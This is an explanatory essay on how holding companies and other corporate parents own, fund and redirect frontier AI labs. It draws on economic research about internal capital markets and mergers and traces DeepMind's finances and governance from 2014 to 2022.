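# AI labs owned by holding companies, and how parents fund, redirect and cut their research

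## How a parent company owns and funds an AI lab

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Some, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are independent companies that raise money from outside investors. Others belong to larger groups. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which also owns Google Search and YouTube. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has belonged to the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. The researchers behind Meta's models work for the same company that runs Facebook and Instagram. In each case, the larger company pays for the lab's staff and compute (the chips and data-centre time needed to train and run models) and can change what the lab works on.

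A lab's parent is the company that controls it. A holding company is a parent whose main business is owning and controlling other companies rather than making or selling things itself. Whether holding companies are more likely than other parents to cut or redirect research is a separate question from whether parents do so at all. Answering it requires terms for the different ways a corporate group can have a lab.

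### Four ways to have a lab

The simplest arrangement is a division, a part of the company that has no legal existence of its own and so cannot own a patent, sign a contract or go bankrupt. The chief executive or a deputy picks its head, and the company owns whatever its researchers invent. The company includes the lab's cost in its total research spending and does not report it separately. Any shares researchers receive are in the whole company. Meta's labs are divisions.

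A wholly owned subsidiary is a legally separate company with its own directors and accounts, but the parent holds all its shares. DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company that Google bought in 2014, is the easiest to study because British law requires it to publish accounts. On paper, the power to appoint its directors runs through a chain of companies with Alphabet at the top. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* lists DeepMind Holdings Limited as holding at least 75% of the votes and the right to appoint or remove directors. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 lists Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan as the directors that year. Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab, was not a director.

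DeepMind's only business is research for the rest of the Alphabet group. Its turnover of £1,325 million in 2024 came from other Alphabet companies, under service agreements that include a margin. This exceeded its administrative expenses by about 19%, and DeepMind made £174 million after tax. In 2019 it lost £477 million, which it charged to its shareholder's funds (DeepMind, 2020). Alphabet bore the cost in both years, and whether DeepMind shows a profit depends largely on how much other Alphabet companies pay it. Google LLC, an intermediate parent, has also promised in writing to support DeepMind for at least twelve months after the directors approved the accounts.

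The service agreements are also relevant to who owns the intellectual property, because a customer that commissions research normally owns the results. DeepMind's balance sheet lists £1.2 million of goodwill but no patents or software. This is limited evidence about ownership, because the company writes off research costs in the year it incurs them, so methods its researchers invent would not appear as assets whoever owned them. DeepMind has issued only one ordinary share, which DeepMind Holdings owns, so researchers cannot own shares in the lab. Any shares in their pay would ordinarily be Alphabet's, whose value depends on Search and YouTube as well as on DeepMind.

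Google DeepMind now works much like a division, although it still contains a subsidiary company, DeepMind. In DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a statement on how the board does its job, the directors explain that other Alphabet companies employ the workforce directly. When Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a research division inside Google, in 2023, the directors reported that the change had no effect on the company's operations.

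An incubated lab starts inside an investment group or company, which chooses the founder, hires the first researchers and pays the first bills, usually through a new company. The terms are more negotiable than in a division. Founders may get shares in the lab itself, and the group may keep the patents or leave them with the new company. The group carries the losses until outsiders invest. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, is an example inside Alphabet, though it is not a frontier lab. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to American regulators, places Isomorphic Labs in Other Bets, which combines the group's non-Google businesses. Other Bets lost $7.5 billion that year, according to Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*.

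The loosest arrangement is a minority stake, a share too small to control a company by votes alone. The company's board appoints the chief executive, the company keeps its patents and models, and its researchers hold shares in it. The investor can lose no more than it put in. Any influence beyond its votes must come through a board seat or a contract, such as a licence to use the company's models or an agreement to supply its compute. A small shareholder also has little say when the company changes hands. Tesla's shares in xAI became SpaceX shares when SpaceX took over xAI. The resulting holding is less than 1% of SpaceX, according to ChainCatcher (2026), a cryptocurrency news site.

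### The parent's levers

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as an effective capacity, held by identifiable people, to challenge a decision and stop it while that can still change the outcome. The paper is about the safety of AI systems, but the definition also applies to budgets, where control depends on who can refuse a decision and who can overrule the refusal. The head of a wholly owned lab can object to the parent's decision, but the parent usually has several ways to go ahead anyway.

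The most familiar way for a parent company to control an AI lab is through the annual budget. Alphabet, for instance, monitors the results of its segments against an annual plan. When headquarters, rather than a bank or a stock market, divides money among units, economists call this an internal capital market. Hiring is a second means of control. DeepMind's directors count reliance on other group companies for talent among the company's main risks, so a hiring freeze elsewhere in Alphabet could affect the lab without anyone deciding to change its research. A parent can also put the lab's head under a different executive, whose targets the research then has to serve. It can require its own approval before researchers publish a paper, and it can sell the lab, close it or merge it into another unit.

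Compute now gives a parent company its strongest control over a lab, mainly because it takes so much of the money. SpaceX spent $10.1 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, and Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026) attributes $7.72 billion of that, about three-quarters, to AI. Independent labs face bills on a similar scale. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A well-known researcher who dislikes a parent's decision can easily find another job, but finding comparable compute is much harder, which weakens the threat to leave.

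A lab usually shares its parent's computing capacity with other parts of the business. Alphabet uses its technical infrastructure for its own products, for Google Cloud customers and for developing models, so Cloud cannot sell the chip time that goes to research. Cloud's operating profit rose from $6.1 billion in 2024 to $13.9 billion in 2025, which makes using that time for research more expensive.

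SpaceX owns xAI, a lab that competes with Anthropic, and also rents compute to Anthropic. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. Over a full year that would come to $15 billion, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. These payments show how much revenue a parent can give up by keeping capacity for its own researchers, though the contract does not establish that xAI was short of chips.

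Layoffs leave notices and departure dates, but a manager can move a research team down the queue for a computing cluster with almost no public trace, and can move it up again the next month.

### How to recognise deprioritisation

Deprioritisation means a cut in a team's budget, compute, staff or control over its agenda, relative to the parent's other uses for the same resources. The definition leaves out motive because outsiders can seldom see it. A lab whose budget grows by a fifth while the group's AI spending doubles has been deprioritised, because its share of that spending has fallen. A parent can also give a lab more money while taking over the choice of research problems. This is redirection rather than a cut in funds, and the two need separate evidence.

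| What changes | Where an outsider can look | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The lab's spending as a share of the group's, in company accounts and segment results | The group books the cost in another company |
| Compute | Named staff who describe allocations; contracts that rent capacity to outsiders | A new data centre opens late |
| Staff | Headcount, layoff notices, transfers to product teams, posts left empty | Rivals pay more |
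| Say over the agenda | The lab head's new boss, abandoned projects, new approval steps for papers | Secrecy or safety rules that apply across the whole group |
| Separate existence | Sale, merger or closure | Two teams were doing the same work |

DeepMind's accounts for 2024 show that staff and related costs rose by 22%, to £1,012 million, while turnover fell by 13% and administrative expenses by 20%. An outsider could easily misread those two falls as a parent cutting back its lab. Other administrative expenses dropped from about £564 million to £102 million. The directors attributed the overall decrease in administrative expenses to smaller recharges from other group companies, but did not break those recharges down.

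If the recharges included compute, DeepMind may have used less of it, but it seems more likely that another part of the group began paying for it. DeepMind's own computer equipment has a book value of zero, so the machines its researchers use to train models almost certainly belong to other Alphabet companies. Staff numbers are a better guide here than turnover. Compute figures would be better still, but the accounts contain none.

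### Which groups are holding companies

Alphabet is a holding company in the strict sense. It became Google's parent in 2015 through what its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* call a "holding company reorganization". Management describes the group as "a collection of businesses" and says the structure is meant to give each of them strong leaders and independence. But Alphabet has centralised its work on frontier models, which it reports under Alphabet-level activities. These activities, which also include shared corporate costs, lost $16.8 billion in 2025, up from $10.5 billion in 2024. So even a strict holding company may run its main lab centrally. Shanda, the private investment group of the Chinese entrepreneur Chen Tianqiao, is also a holding company in the strict sense and has started its own labs.

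SpaceX acts like a holding company but is not one. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) describes a company that designs, makes and operates rockets and satellites, with businesses in space, connectivity and AI. It acquired its lab, xAI, by merger. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), dated 31 January, brings in xAI's parent company through a wholly owned subsidiary created for the deal. The xAI group already included the social network X, which it had bought in March 2025, according to the chronology in *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026).

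SpaceX, like a holding company, can fund one of its businesses with money from another. Its connectivity business, mostly the Starlink satellite network, earned $7.2 billion in 2025 before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items, while its AI business lost $1.2 billion on the same measure. On the fuller measure that Morningstar gives, the AI business lost $6.4 billion. Elon Musk held 84.3% of the votes in June 2026 and could choose a majority of the board, so he can decide how much of the connectivity earnings to spend on AI.

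Some holding companies that sell AI have no lab. Upstarts Media's *Meet The Startup Trying To Build The Berkshire Hathaway For AI Services* (2025) profiles one of them, Infinity Constellation, which launched with $17 million of investment and eight subsidiaries in fields such as recruiting, design and regulatory approvals. The subsidiaries share back-office software and staff, and bring AI to small firms that lack the people to adapt tools from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Invisible Technologies, the AI training company where Infinity began, owns just under half of Infinity. It can still have a lot of influence without a majority stake, partly because Francis Pedraza is executive chairman of both companies.

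Infinity fits the dictionary definition of a holding company better than SpaceX does, but it trains no frontier models, and its launch funding would pay for only about ten hours of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX. Infinity's headquarters also has no large stock of compute to give or withhold, so we can learn little from it about how parents treat frontier research.

Meta is a more useful comparison, although it is a single operating company whose labs are divisions, not a holding company. It competes with Alphabet for the same researchers and chips. If Meta cut or redirected the same kinds of research in the same years, pressure from rivals or the cost of compute would explain Alphabet's decisions better than its holding-company form. But founders hold most of the votes at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, so comparing the three cannot separate the effect of size and competition from the effect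 of founder control.

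## What economists knew about research inside large companies before the AI labs

By the time Google bought DeepMind in 2014, economists had spent decades studying how a company's headquarters divides money among its businesses. Most of them studied conglomerates, which own businesses in several unrelated industries. A conglomerate resembles a holding company, although it may run its businesses as divisions rather than subsidiaries. The theories require only a headquarters that can move money between units, so they apply to Meta as well as to Alphabet. If they are right, a lab's troubles come much more from sharing a budget with other businesses than from the group's legal form.

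### Picking winners

The headquarters of a group can move money from one division to another because it owns both, whereas a bank cannot take back money it has lent to one company and give it to another. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, called this practice winner-picking. He showed that it can create value even when headquarters cannot raise more money from outside than its units could have raised alone. For example, if two separate companies raise 50 each, each will spend its own 50, even if one has a much better project. A group that raises the same 100 can put all of it into the better project.

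Stein's model also implies that headquarters sometimes picks winners better when it oversees a small, focused set of projects. To pick winners, headquarters only needs to rank projects correctly. An executive who is too optimistic about chemicals will overrate every chemicals project and may still rank them correctly against each other, but will misjudge them against shipping projects. By this reasoning, it is harder for SpaceX to rank language models against rockets than for an independent AI company to rank one model against another.

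Many chief executives enjoy running large companies, and some spend too much for that reason. Scharfstein and Stein explained in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* that this need not prevent winner-picking, which means moving money from weaker projects to better ones. Whatever the total budget, a chief executive who wants to run a large company will prefer a valuable one, and so has a reason to fund the better projects.

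### Why strong divisions may subsidise weak ones

Economists were puzzled that diversified companies seemed to trade at lower values than comparable portfolios of specialised firms. In 2000, Scharfstein and Stein looked for the cause in bargaining between chief executives and the managers below them.

Their model has two divisions, each with its own manager, and two periods. In the first period the managers divide their time between productive work and making themselves attractive to other employers, for instance by attending conferences and accepting needless speaking engagements. In the second period the chief executive has new capital to divide and wants to keep both managers, who by then know things that a replacement would not. A manager stays only if

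wage + γ × output of the division ≥ value of the outside offer

Here γ is the small fraction of the division's output that the manager enjoys as a private benefit, such as the status of running something big. A division with more capital produces more, so the chief executive can satisfy a restless manager with a higher wage or a bigger budget.

The manager of a weak division gives up less by neglecting the job, and so spends more time seeking outside offers. The manager of a strong division expects a large budget anyway and has little reason to seek them. The chief executive therefore has to offer the weak division's manager something extra. Higher wages would use cash she could spend on other things or reduce the profits that determine her bonus. If she moves capital out of the strong division instead, she bears only a fraction φ of the lost output, the share she enjoys herself, and outside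 investors bear the rest. She therefore prefers to offer capital, and the strong division subsidises the weak one, a pattern Scharfstein and Stein called "socialism".

They also worked out a limit on this misallocation. The chief executive stops shifting capital to the weak division, at the latest, when the last pound invested in the strong division would produce 1 + γ/φ times as much as the last pound invested in the weak one. If she and the manager each enjoy 2% of output (γ = φ = 0.02), the ratio is 2. If she cared about output as much as the investors do, φ would be 1 and the ratio only 1.02. The misallocation disappears when both divisions are weak. Taking capital from one manager to please the other would then only mean paying the first one more, so she pays both in cash. Large distortions therefore occur only in companies whose divisions have very different prospects, which are also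 the companies that gain most from a break-up.

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a weak division is one where new investment produces little, whatever its current profits. A lab that loses money but has good prospects is therefore the strong division in a group with a large mature business, and the model predicts that the mature business will receive too much capital at the lab's expense. Scharfstein and Stein thought this result would hold even if people in better industries could get outside offers more easily, unless the effect was large. It probably is large in AI, because rival labs compete for the same few researchers, and a parent may then need to offer its lab more capital to keep them.

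The evidence available in 2000 mostly supported the model. Scharfstein and Stein cited work by Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, who found that diversified companies invested more in weak lines of business than stand-alone firms did, and less in strong ones. The gap was widest where the prospects of a company's businesses differed most. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (1998), Scharfstein found that investment by conglomerate divisions hardly responded to their industry's prospects, though it did so more where top managers owned more of the company. By 1994, only 53 of the 165 conglomerates in his sample were still independent and diversified. Another 55 had sold unrelated divisions to concentrate on one core business, and they then invested more like their specialised peers.

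Judith Chevalier objected in 1999 that conglomerate divisions may differ from stand-alone firms in ways researchers cannot observe. Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein partly addressed this by following the same divisions before and after conglomerates spun them off. A division's investment responded much less to its prospects while the conglomerate owned it. The finding on managers' shareholdings suggests that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who own large stakes in the companies they run, have more reason than most chief executives to fund their best units. They also have more freedom to favour a pet project. Scharfstein and Stein accepted such favouritism as an exception to the rule that chief executives want valuable empires.

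In April 2010, Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes sent a questionnaire to 992 diversified companies in 11 western European countries, and 115 chief financial officers (11.6%) completed it (*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, 2024). The officers reported often moving money from divisions with strong cash flow to divisions with little cash but good opportunities, as Stein supposed. Many also said that allocations were more even than financial criteria would suggest. The most prominent reason was that employees and outsiders see a division's budget as a sign of what headquarters thinks of it. Because the response rate was low and the answers were self-reported, the survey is better evidence of how executives think about allocating money than of how well companies do it.

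On average, about 40% of capital spending in the survey needed no explicit approval from headquarters, although nearly all the companies required it for major investments. Almost any company would count a cluster of chips for training frontier models as major, so an AI lab would gain little from this freedom. The finance chiefs also told Hoang and colleagues that shortages of resources other than money, such as staff, affected which projects went ahead. Economic models had mostly overlooked such limits, which now include compute.

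### The cost of being free to change course

A headquarters that always picks the right project can still discourage its researchers. Brusco and Panunzi (2005), in *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets*, assumed that managers value the funds they control. If managers expect headquarters to give the funds they earn to whichever division can use them best, they have less reason to work to earn them. This weaker incentive can lower the company's value even when each reallocation is efficient.

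In a purely illustrative example, a researcher chooses how much effort, e, to put into a project, and e is also the probability that the project succeeds. Effort costs the researcher e²/2, and success brings a personal reward of 0.5, perhaps in reputation. The researcher must do the work before knowing whether the funding will survive, and expects it to survive with probability q. The expected gain is 0.5qe − e²/2, which is greatest when e = 0.5q.

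The company's amounts are on a different scale, say millions of pounds. The project costs 30 and a success is worth 100. A researcher who is sure of the funding (q = 1) chooses e = 0.5, so the project returns 50 on average and nets 20. If the researcher thinks the funding has only a 40% chance of surviving, e falls to 0.2. The project then returns 20 on average, less than its cost, so the company drops it even though the idea is as good as before. The project is worth funding only if the researcher puts the chance of continued funding above 60%.

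Suppose the doubt arises because, with probability 0.6, a better use for the money will appear, worth G after its own costs. A product team might want the same chips, or an outside customer might want to rent them, as Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX. A company that commits to the project regardless earns 20. A company that stays free to switch earns G if the better use appears. Otherwise it earns nothing, because the discouraged researcher's project is no longer worth funding. On average it earns 0.6G, which exceeds 20 only when G is greater than about 33.

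However, headquarters will want to break its promise at a much lower value of G. Once the researcher has put in the full effort, the company gains by moving the money whenever G exceeds 20. If G is 25, it gains 5 each time it does so, but once researchers have learned to expect this, it earns only 15 on average, compared with 20 if it could commit. Rare opportunities have to be worth even more for freedom to beat commitment. If the better use appears with probability 0.1, the researcher chooses e = 0.45, the project nets 15 in the nine cases out of ten when it goes ahead, and G has to exceed 65.

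Mathews and Robinson, in *Market Structure, Internal Capital Markets, and the Boundaries of the Firm*, described the same trade-off between groups and independent companies. A group has more flexibility later, but an independent company can commit more easily now, partly because it has nowhere else to put its money. They added that a group's wealth can deter a rival from entering a market, but a rival may also deliberately raise a lot of money in the hope that the group will retreat to its other businesses.

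A contract is unlikely to solve the problem, because a division cannot sue its owner, and a parent controls both sides of any agreement with a subsidiary it controls. Scharfstein and Stein similarly assumed that no court could enforce a contract fixing how much a company invests in each division. Robinson (2008), in *Strategic Alliances and the Boundaries of the Firm*, argued that this is why companies sometimes prefer an alliance, a long-term contract with a legally separate organisation, to a project of their own. The partner can enforce the contract, so its managers have a reason to put in the effort. Robinson found that companies use alliances for projects that are riskier than their mainstream business, a category that includes a good deal of research. Google's stake in Discovery Loop, a company started by a team that had left, similarly puts a legal boundary between the researchers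 and Google's budget.

### Who owns an invention, and who decides

The parties to a research contract cannot describe an invention that does not exist yet, but they can agree in advance who will own it. Aghion and Tirole (1994), in *On the Management of Innovation*, analysed how that choice affects the frequency and size of innovations. An owner captures more of an invention's value and so has more reason to invest in it. Researchers should therefore own the results if their effort and ideas matter more than the customer's money and equipment, and otherwise the customer should. Researchers with no money of their own may be unable to buy the rights even when they would be the better owners. By this logic, the rising cost of compute strengthens the case for ownership by the parent, while the scarcity of people with good ideas strengthens the case for the lab.

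Aghion and Tirole used the theory to explain several common features of research employment. Under a shop right, for example, an employer may use an invention that an employee made with its resources, although the employee keeps the patent. A trailer clause gives the employer a claim on inventions that an employee makes for a period after leaving. Both give the employer part of an invention's value without specifying in advance what the researcher will work on.

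Owning a lab does not guarantee control over its work. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. A chief executive who cannot judge whether a training method is promising will usually approve what the lab's head recommends, which gives the lab's head real authority without formal authority. This arrangement encourages researchers to take the initiative, but the company loses some control over what they do.

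Several conditions give subordinates more real authority. Overload is the most relevant here, because an executive who oversees many units has less time to check each one. A sprawling group might therefore leave its researchers more freedom than a small company would. Putting the group's AI work under one senior executive reverses this, even if the lab's formal status stays the same.

The labour market also protects researchers, but a merger can weaken that protection. When two companies that could both use a specialist merge, the specialist loses a possible bidder and some of the reward for developing scarce skills. Fulghieri and Sevilir argued in *Mergers Spin Offs and Employee Incentives* that mergers are therefore likely to be inefficient in industries that depend on innovation, even though the merged company has more market power. They also argued that a large company can gain by spinning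 off a unit, despite losing economies of scale and its internal capital market. It may even benefit from making room for new competitors, because competition for staff gives employees a reason to invest in their skills.

### What happened to inventors after mergers

The most direct test of these ideas on research is *Firm Boundaries Matter* (Seru, 2014), which uses patents. The paper argues that researchers know more about a novel project than headquarters does, and may oversell it if they fear losing their budget. Executives who realise this become reluctant to fund novel projects. A headquarters that actively moves money around, as winner-picking requires, could therefore end up with mediocre research.

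Comparing conglomerates with other companies is a poor way to test how conglomerates affect research, because they may buy firms whose best ideas are already behind them. Seru instead compared targets in completed friendly mergers with targets whose mergers failed for reasons unrelated to their research, such as the stock market crash of 1987. If chance decided which deals went through, the targets of failed mergers show what would have happened to the acquired firms without the merger. He measured novelty by the average number of later citations to a company's patents, and compared each group before and after the merger date.

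Research novelty fell by about 60% in the acquired firms relative to the failed targets. The fall occurred in mergers that took firms into diversified companies, and was greater where the acquirer already ran an active internal capital market. Novelty did not fall this way in mergers within one line of business. This makes it less likely that the failed targets had worked harder because they lost a deal, since failed targets in same-industry mergers would have faced the same pressure. The acquired firms also produced fewer patents, according to Seru's abstract.

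Inventors did not leave the acquired firms at a noticeably higher rate than they left firms whose mergers fell through. The decline came mostly from those who stayed, and the impact of the average inventor's patents fell by more than half. An outsider who judged the merged labs by headcount would have missed most of the change. Inventors may have become less ambitious, or their new managers may have refused to fund ambitious work, and Seru thought both could contribute.

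The acquirers seem to have noticed the fall in novelty. Their market value and accounting performance did not differ from those of the comparison group, and they formed more alliances and joint ventures after the merger. About 40% of the fall occurred where the acquirer later formed one. Seru read this as companies moving uncertain research outside their boundaries, much as Robinson's theory would predict. He also found that conglomerates with more novel research tended to let their divisions control their own research budgets, though this is only a correlation.

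Koh, Wang and You (2020) used a similar design and also found that acquired firms became less innovative than targets whose deals were withdrawn, but research productivity rose significantly for the acquirers and for the combined companies. Across their wider sample, conglomerates innovated more than single-business firms while spending less on research. They did best when their businesses used related technologies or when senior executives coordinated the research. Studying only the acquired firm may therefore make some knowledge look lost when its owner is using it elsewhere.

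*Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries*, by Bena, Erel and colleagues, compared the text of patents by the same lead inventors before and after a merger. After completed mergers, the patents of the acquired firm's inventors became 28.9% to 46.8% more specific to those of the acquirer's inventors. In an AI lab, this would count as redirecting research rather than cutting it. An inventor who works on the acquirer's problems may win fewer citations from everyone else and still be worth more to the company. According to the Lazaridis Institute's *How do alliances formed by technology conglomerates facilitate innovation?*, Kai Li, Jiaping Qiu and Jin Wang found that companies that assemble a range of technologies through mergers and alliances went on to produce more patents that were unique or influential. They attributed this to shared knowledge.

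These studies weaken the conclusion that the whole company becomes less inventive, but not Seru's finding about acquired teams. They also suggest that it matters how close the lab's work is to the parent's business. DeepMind's machine learning was much closer to Google's business than the research in a diversifying merger usually is, so by Seru's evidence its research was less likely to suffer than that of a lab bought by a mining group. Patent citations are only a rough guide to AI research, which is often published in papers or kept secret inside a product.

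### Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and the retreat from science

Mergers once created many of the corporate laboratories whose decline economists later studied. Creanza (2025), in *Factories of Ideas*, examined the American merger wave of 1895 to 1904, when more than 2,600 firms combined into corporate giants such as U.S. Steel and DuPont. The firms merged for reasons that had little to do with research. Prices had collapsed in the depression of the 1890s, and courts banned cartels but allowed mergers. Creanza compared merging firms with similar firms that stayed independent, and added together the earlier patents of all the firms in each merger so that combining them would not by itself produce an increase. Among firms that already held patents, merging led to about six more patents a year, roughly a fourfold rise, and about 0.6 more breakthroughs a year, roughly a sixfold rise. He defined breakthroughs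 as patents that were both highly original and highly influential.

Laboratories account for much of the gain. Merging raised the probability that one of these firms would open a lab by 16 percentage points, and about half of the extra breakthroughs came from inventors within 50 kilometres of a lab. To check whether labs had just hired better people, Creanza tracked inventors as they changed employers and found that the same people produced more after joining a company with a lab. Across the economy, the merger wave raised breakthroughs between 1905 and 1940 by about 13%. The gain was 30% in science-based fields such as chemistry and electronics, but breakthroughs fell by nearly 7% in fields further from science.

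This may be consistent with Seru's findings. Four in five of these mergers joined only direct competitors, so they resemble the mergers within one line of business in his sample, which did not reduce novelty. A company that dominated one industry could afford a lab and use most of what it invented, and it had few unrelated businesses competing for the lab's money.

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, is the best-known example. Its researchers invented the transistor in 1947, and AT&T paid for work that took many years to become useful. AT&T had a regulated monopoly on most American telephone service and could recover the cost of research through its prices for calls and equipment. In terms of the example above, q was close to 1, because no other division could easily claim the money and no competitor could undercut the prices that supplied it. AT&T could also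 use improvements in almost any part of electronics in its network. The protection came from the monopoly rather than from any promise by the parent, and it ended when the government broke up AT&T in 1984. The lab's later owners had to justify its research in competitive markets and cut it back.

Xerox, which made photocopiers, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. By 1973 PARC's researchers had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, and they went on to develop the Ethernet network. Xerox made a great deal of money from another PARC invention, the laser printer, which was similar to a photocopier and which its sales staff knew how to sell. In 1981 it released an office computer based on the Alto's ideas, but the machine was expensive and sold poorly, and Apple and others built the mass market for graphical computers. PARC's problem differed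 from the one in most of these theories because its researchers had money and freedom, but Xerox could not turn work outside its main business into successful products.

In a 2018 study of large American companies, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi showed that corporate research was declining well before the AI labs appeared. Between 1980 and 2006, company scientists in a range of industries published less. Investors also came to value companies' scientific research less, but they valued patents about as much as before. Large companies still wanted inventions based on science, but they had less reason to do the science themselves when they could license the results or buy a start-up.

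Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, looked for a cause by studying 800,000 publications by American public companies between 1980 and 2015. They used patent citations to see whether a company's own inventors or its rivals were building on each piece of research. Companies produced more research when they used it themselves, and less when rivals used it. Over the period, citations to corporate science rose in both companies' own patents and their rivals' patents, but faster in the rivals'. Xerox fits this pattern, since other companies did so much with PARC's work on computers. The wider economy may still gain when companies build on each other's research. Creanza found that in established science-based fields, breakthroughs also increased among firms that had taken no part in the mergers.

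This explanation for the decline also applies to companies with a single division. An independent AI company whose rivals read its papers and copy its methods has the same reason to publish less as a lab inside Alphabet or Meta. Seru instead found that research becomes less novel after a lab joins a diversified group and has to compete for its budget. The internal capital market is the better explanation if labs inside diversified groups give up long-term projects that comparable independent labs continue.

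## DeepMind's losses and its failed bid for independence, 2014–2021

DeepMind has the longest record of any frontier lab bought by a larger company. Google acquired it in January 2014, and Google, and later Alphabet, covered its losses. DeepMind reported no profit until 2020. During much of that time, its leaders also sought a legal structure that would limit their owner's power over the lab, but Alphabet ended those talks in 2021. DeepMind is a good case for studying the commitment problem because its parent funded its research for years without binding itself to continue.

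### The sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could do the full range of human intellectual work. The aim was unfashionable. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*, describes Hassabis stalling on stage at a conference that August before he could say the term.

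At the end of 2013 DeepMind Technologies had about £32 million in cash, which was plenty for a small research company but would have covered only about three weeks of spending at its 2018 rate. Three directors from its early investors, Jaan Tallinn, Bart Swanson and Luke Nosek, resigned on 24 January 2014, and news of the sale to Google came out within days.

Estimates of what Google paid for DeepMind differ. tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a blog post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, gives $650 million. Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* gives £400 million, then about $660 million. Smith, writing for the news site Sifted, gives $400 million, which may be the £400 million figure with the wrong currency sign.

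Hassabis has told Fortune that he sold DeepMind to Google although Facebook, now Meta, offered more. Google could supply computing power and a steady flow of cash, and it accepted conditions. According to *Book Review*, a Substack article on Mallaby's biography, these included that DeepMind would keep a degree of independence and its London headquarters. Facebook's interest probably helped Hassabis get these terms, and he had no rival buyer in later negotiations with Google.

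### The ethics board

The most unusual condition concerned AGI. A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that DeepMind and Google signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. According to the technology news site 9to5Google, which summarised Hodson's reporting, the contract prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an Ethics Board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind ever created.

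On paper this was a large concession, because it took control of the most valuable thing the lab might ever make away from its owner. But once the sale closed, Google owned the other party to the contract, so the founders could have enforced it only if it gave them rights in their own names. Someone would also have had to decide that a particular system counted as AGI. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, could only play Go. The board therefore had no system on which to use its main power in these years, while Google and Alphabet continued to set the lab's budget.

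DeepMind declined to reveal who sat on the board, so outsiders could not check whether identifiable people could stop a decision in time, which is how Rosenbacke and colleagues define control.

Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, were among the outsiders invited to a safety board meeting at SpaceX, according to Mallaby's biography. Both then backed OpenAI, which opened in December 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, and Hassabis was angry, according to a passage from the biography quoted in a book review on the forum LessWrong. He had hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by gathering the best developers in a single team.

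The episode showed a practical problem with independent oversight. The outsiders who know enough about AI to judge a lab's work often have the money and contacts to start another lab. A company that has lost confidential information this way, or fears it might, has a reason to fill the next board with its own executives. In October 2017 DeepMind also set up a research team on the ethics of AI, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an adviser, but the team could not veto products.

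### Alphabet and Other Bets

In August 2015 Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, announced that Google would become a subsidiary of a new holding company, Alphabet. Page became head of Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai took over Google, including Search, YouTube and the advertising business that earned nearly all the money. Businesses far from Google's main products, such as Calico, which studies ageing, became separate companies under Alphabet. Alphabet began to report their results together as Other Bets.

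The change let investors see how much Google earned before the cost of speculative projects. It also gave each project a chief executive who answered to Alphabet rather than to a Google manager with products to launch. Alphabet reported DeepMind in Other Bets until January 2023, when it moved the lab's costs to Alphabet-level activities because DeepMind was working more closely with the rest of the group.

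DeepMind's separate place in Alphabet gave it some protection from short-term demands. An executive in charge of Search could ask the lab for help but could not give it orders, and headquarters would compare its budget with those of other speculative projects. However, DeepMind had no right to this protection, which depended on management practice. Alphabet could change the lab's place in the group at any time, as it did in 2023.

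The arrangement also relied on Google and Alphabet having different chief executives. In December 2019 Page stepped down and Pichai became chief executive of Alphabet while keeping his job at Google. After that, Pichai would have heard any appeal a lab made to Alphabet against his own decisions at Google. Suleyman announced the same month that he was leaving DeepMind for a policy role at Google.

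### Who paid for the research

DeepMind had almost no customers outside the group. DeepMind Technologies' *Report and Financial Statements* (2018) shows that turnover rose from £40 million in 2016 to £54 million in 2017, all of it technical service fees from other group companies. The company lost £302 million that year. The table covers the following five years, when income from the group overtook the lab's costs.

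| Year | Turnover (£m) | Administrative expenses (£m) | Turnover as a share of expenses | Profit or loss after tax (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 103 | 568 | 18% | −470 |
| 2019 | 265 | 717 | 37% | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 | 106% | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | 109% | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | 107% | 61 |

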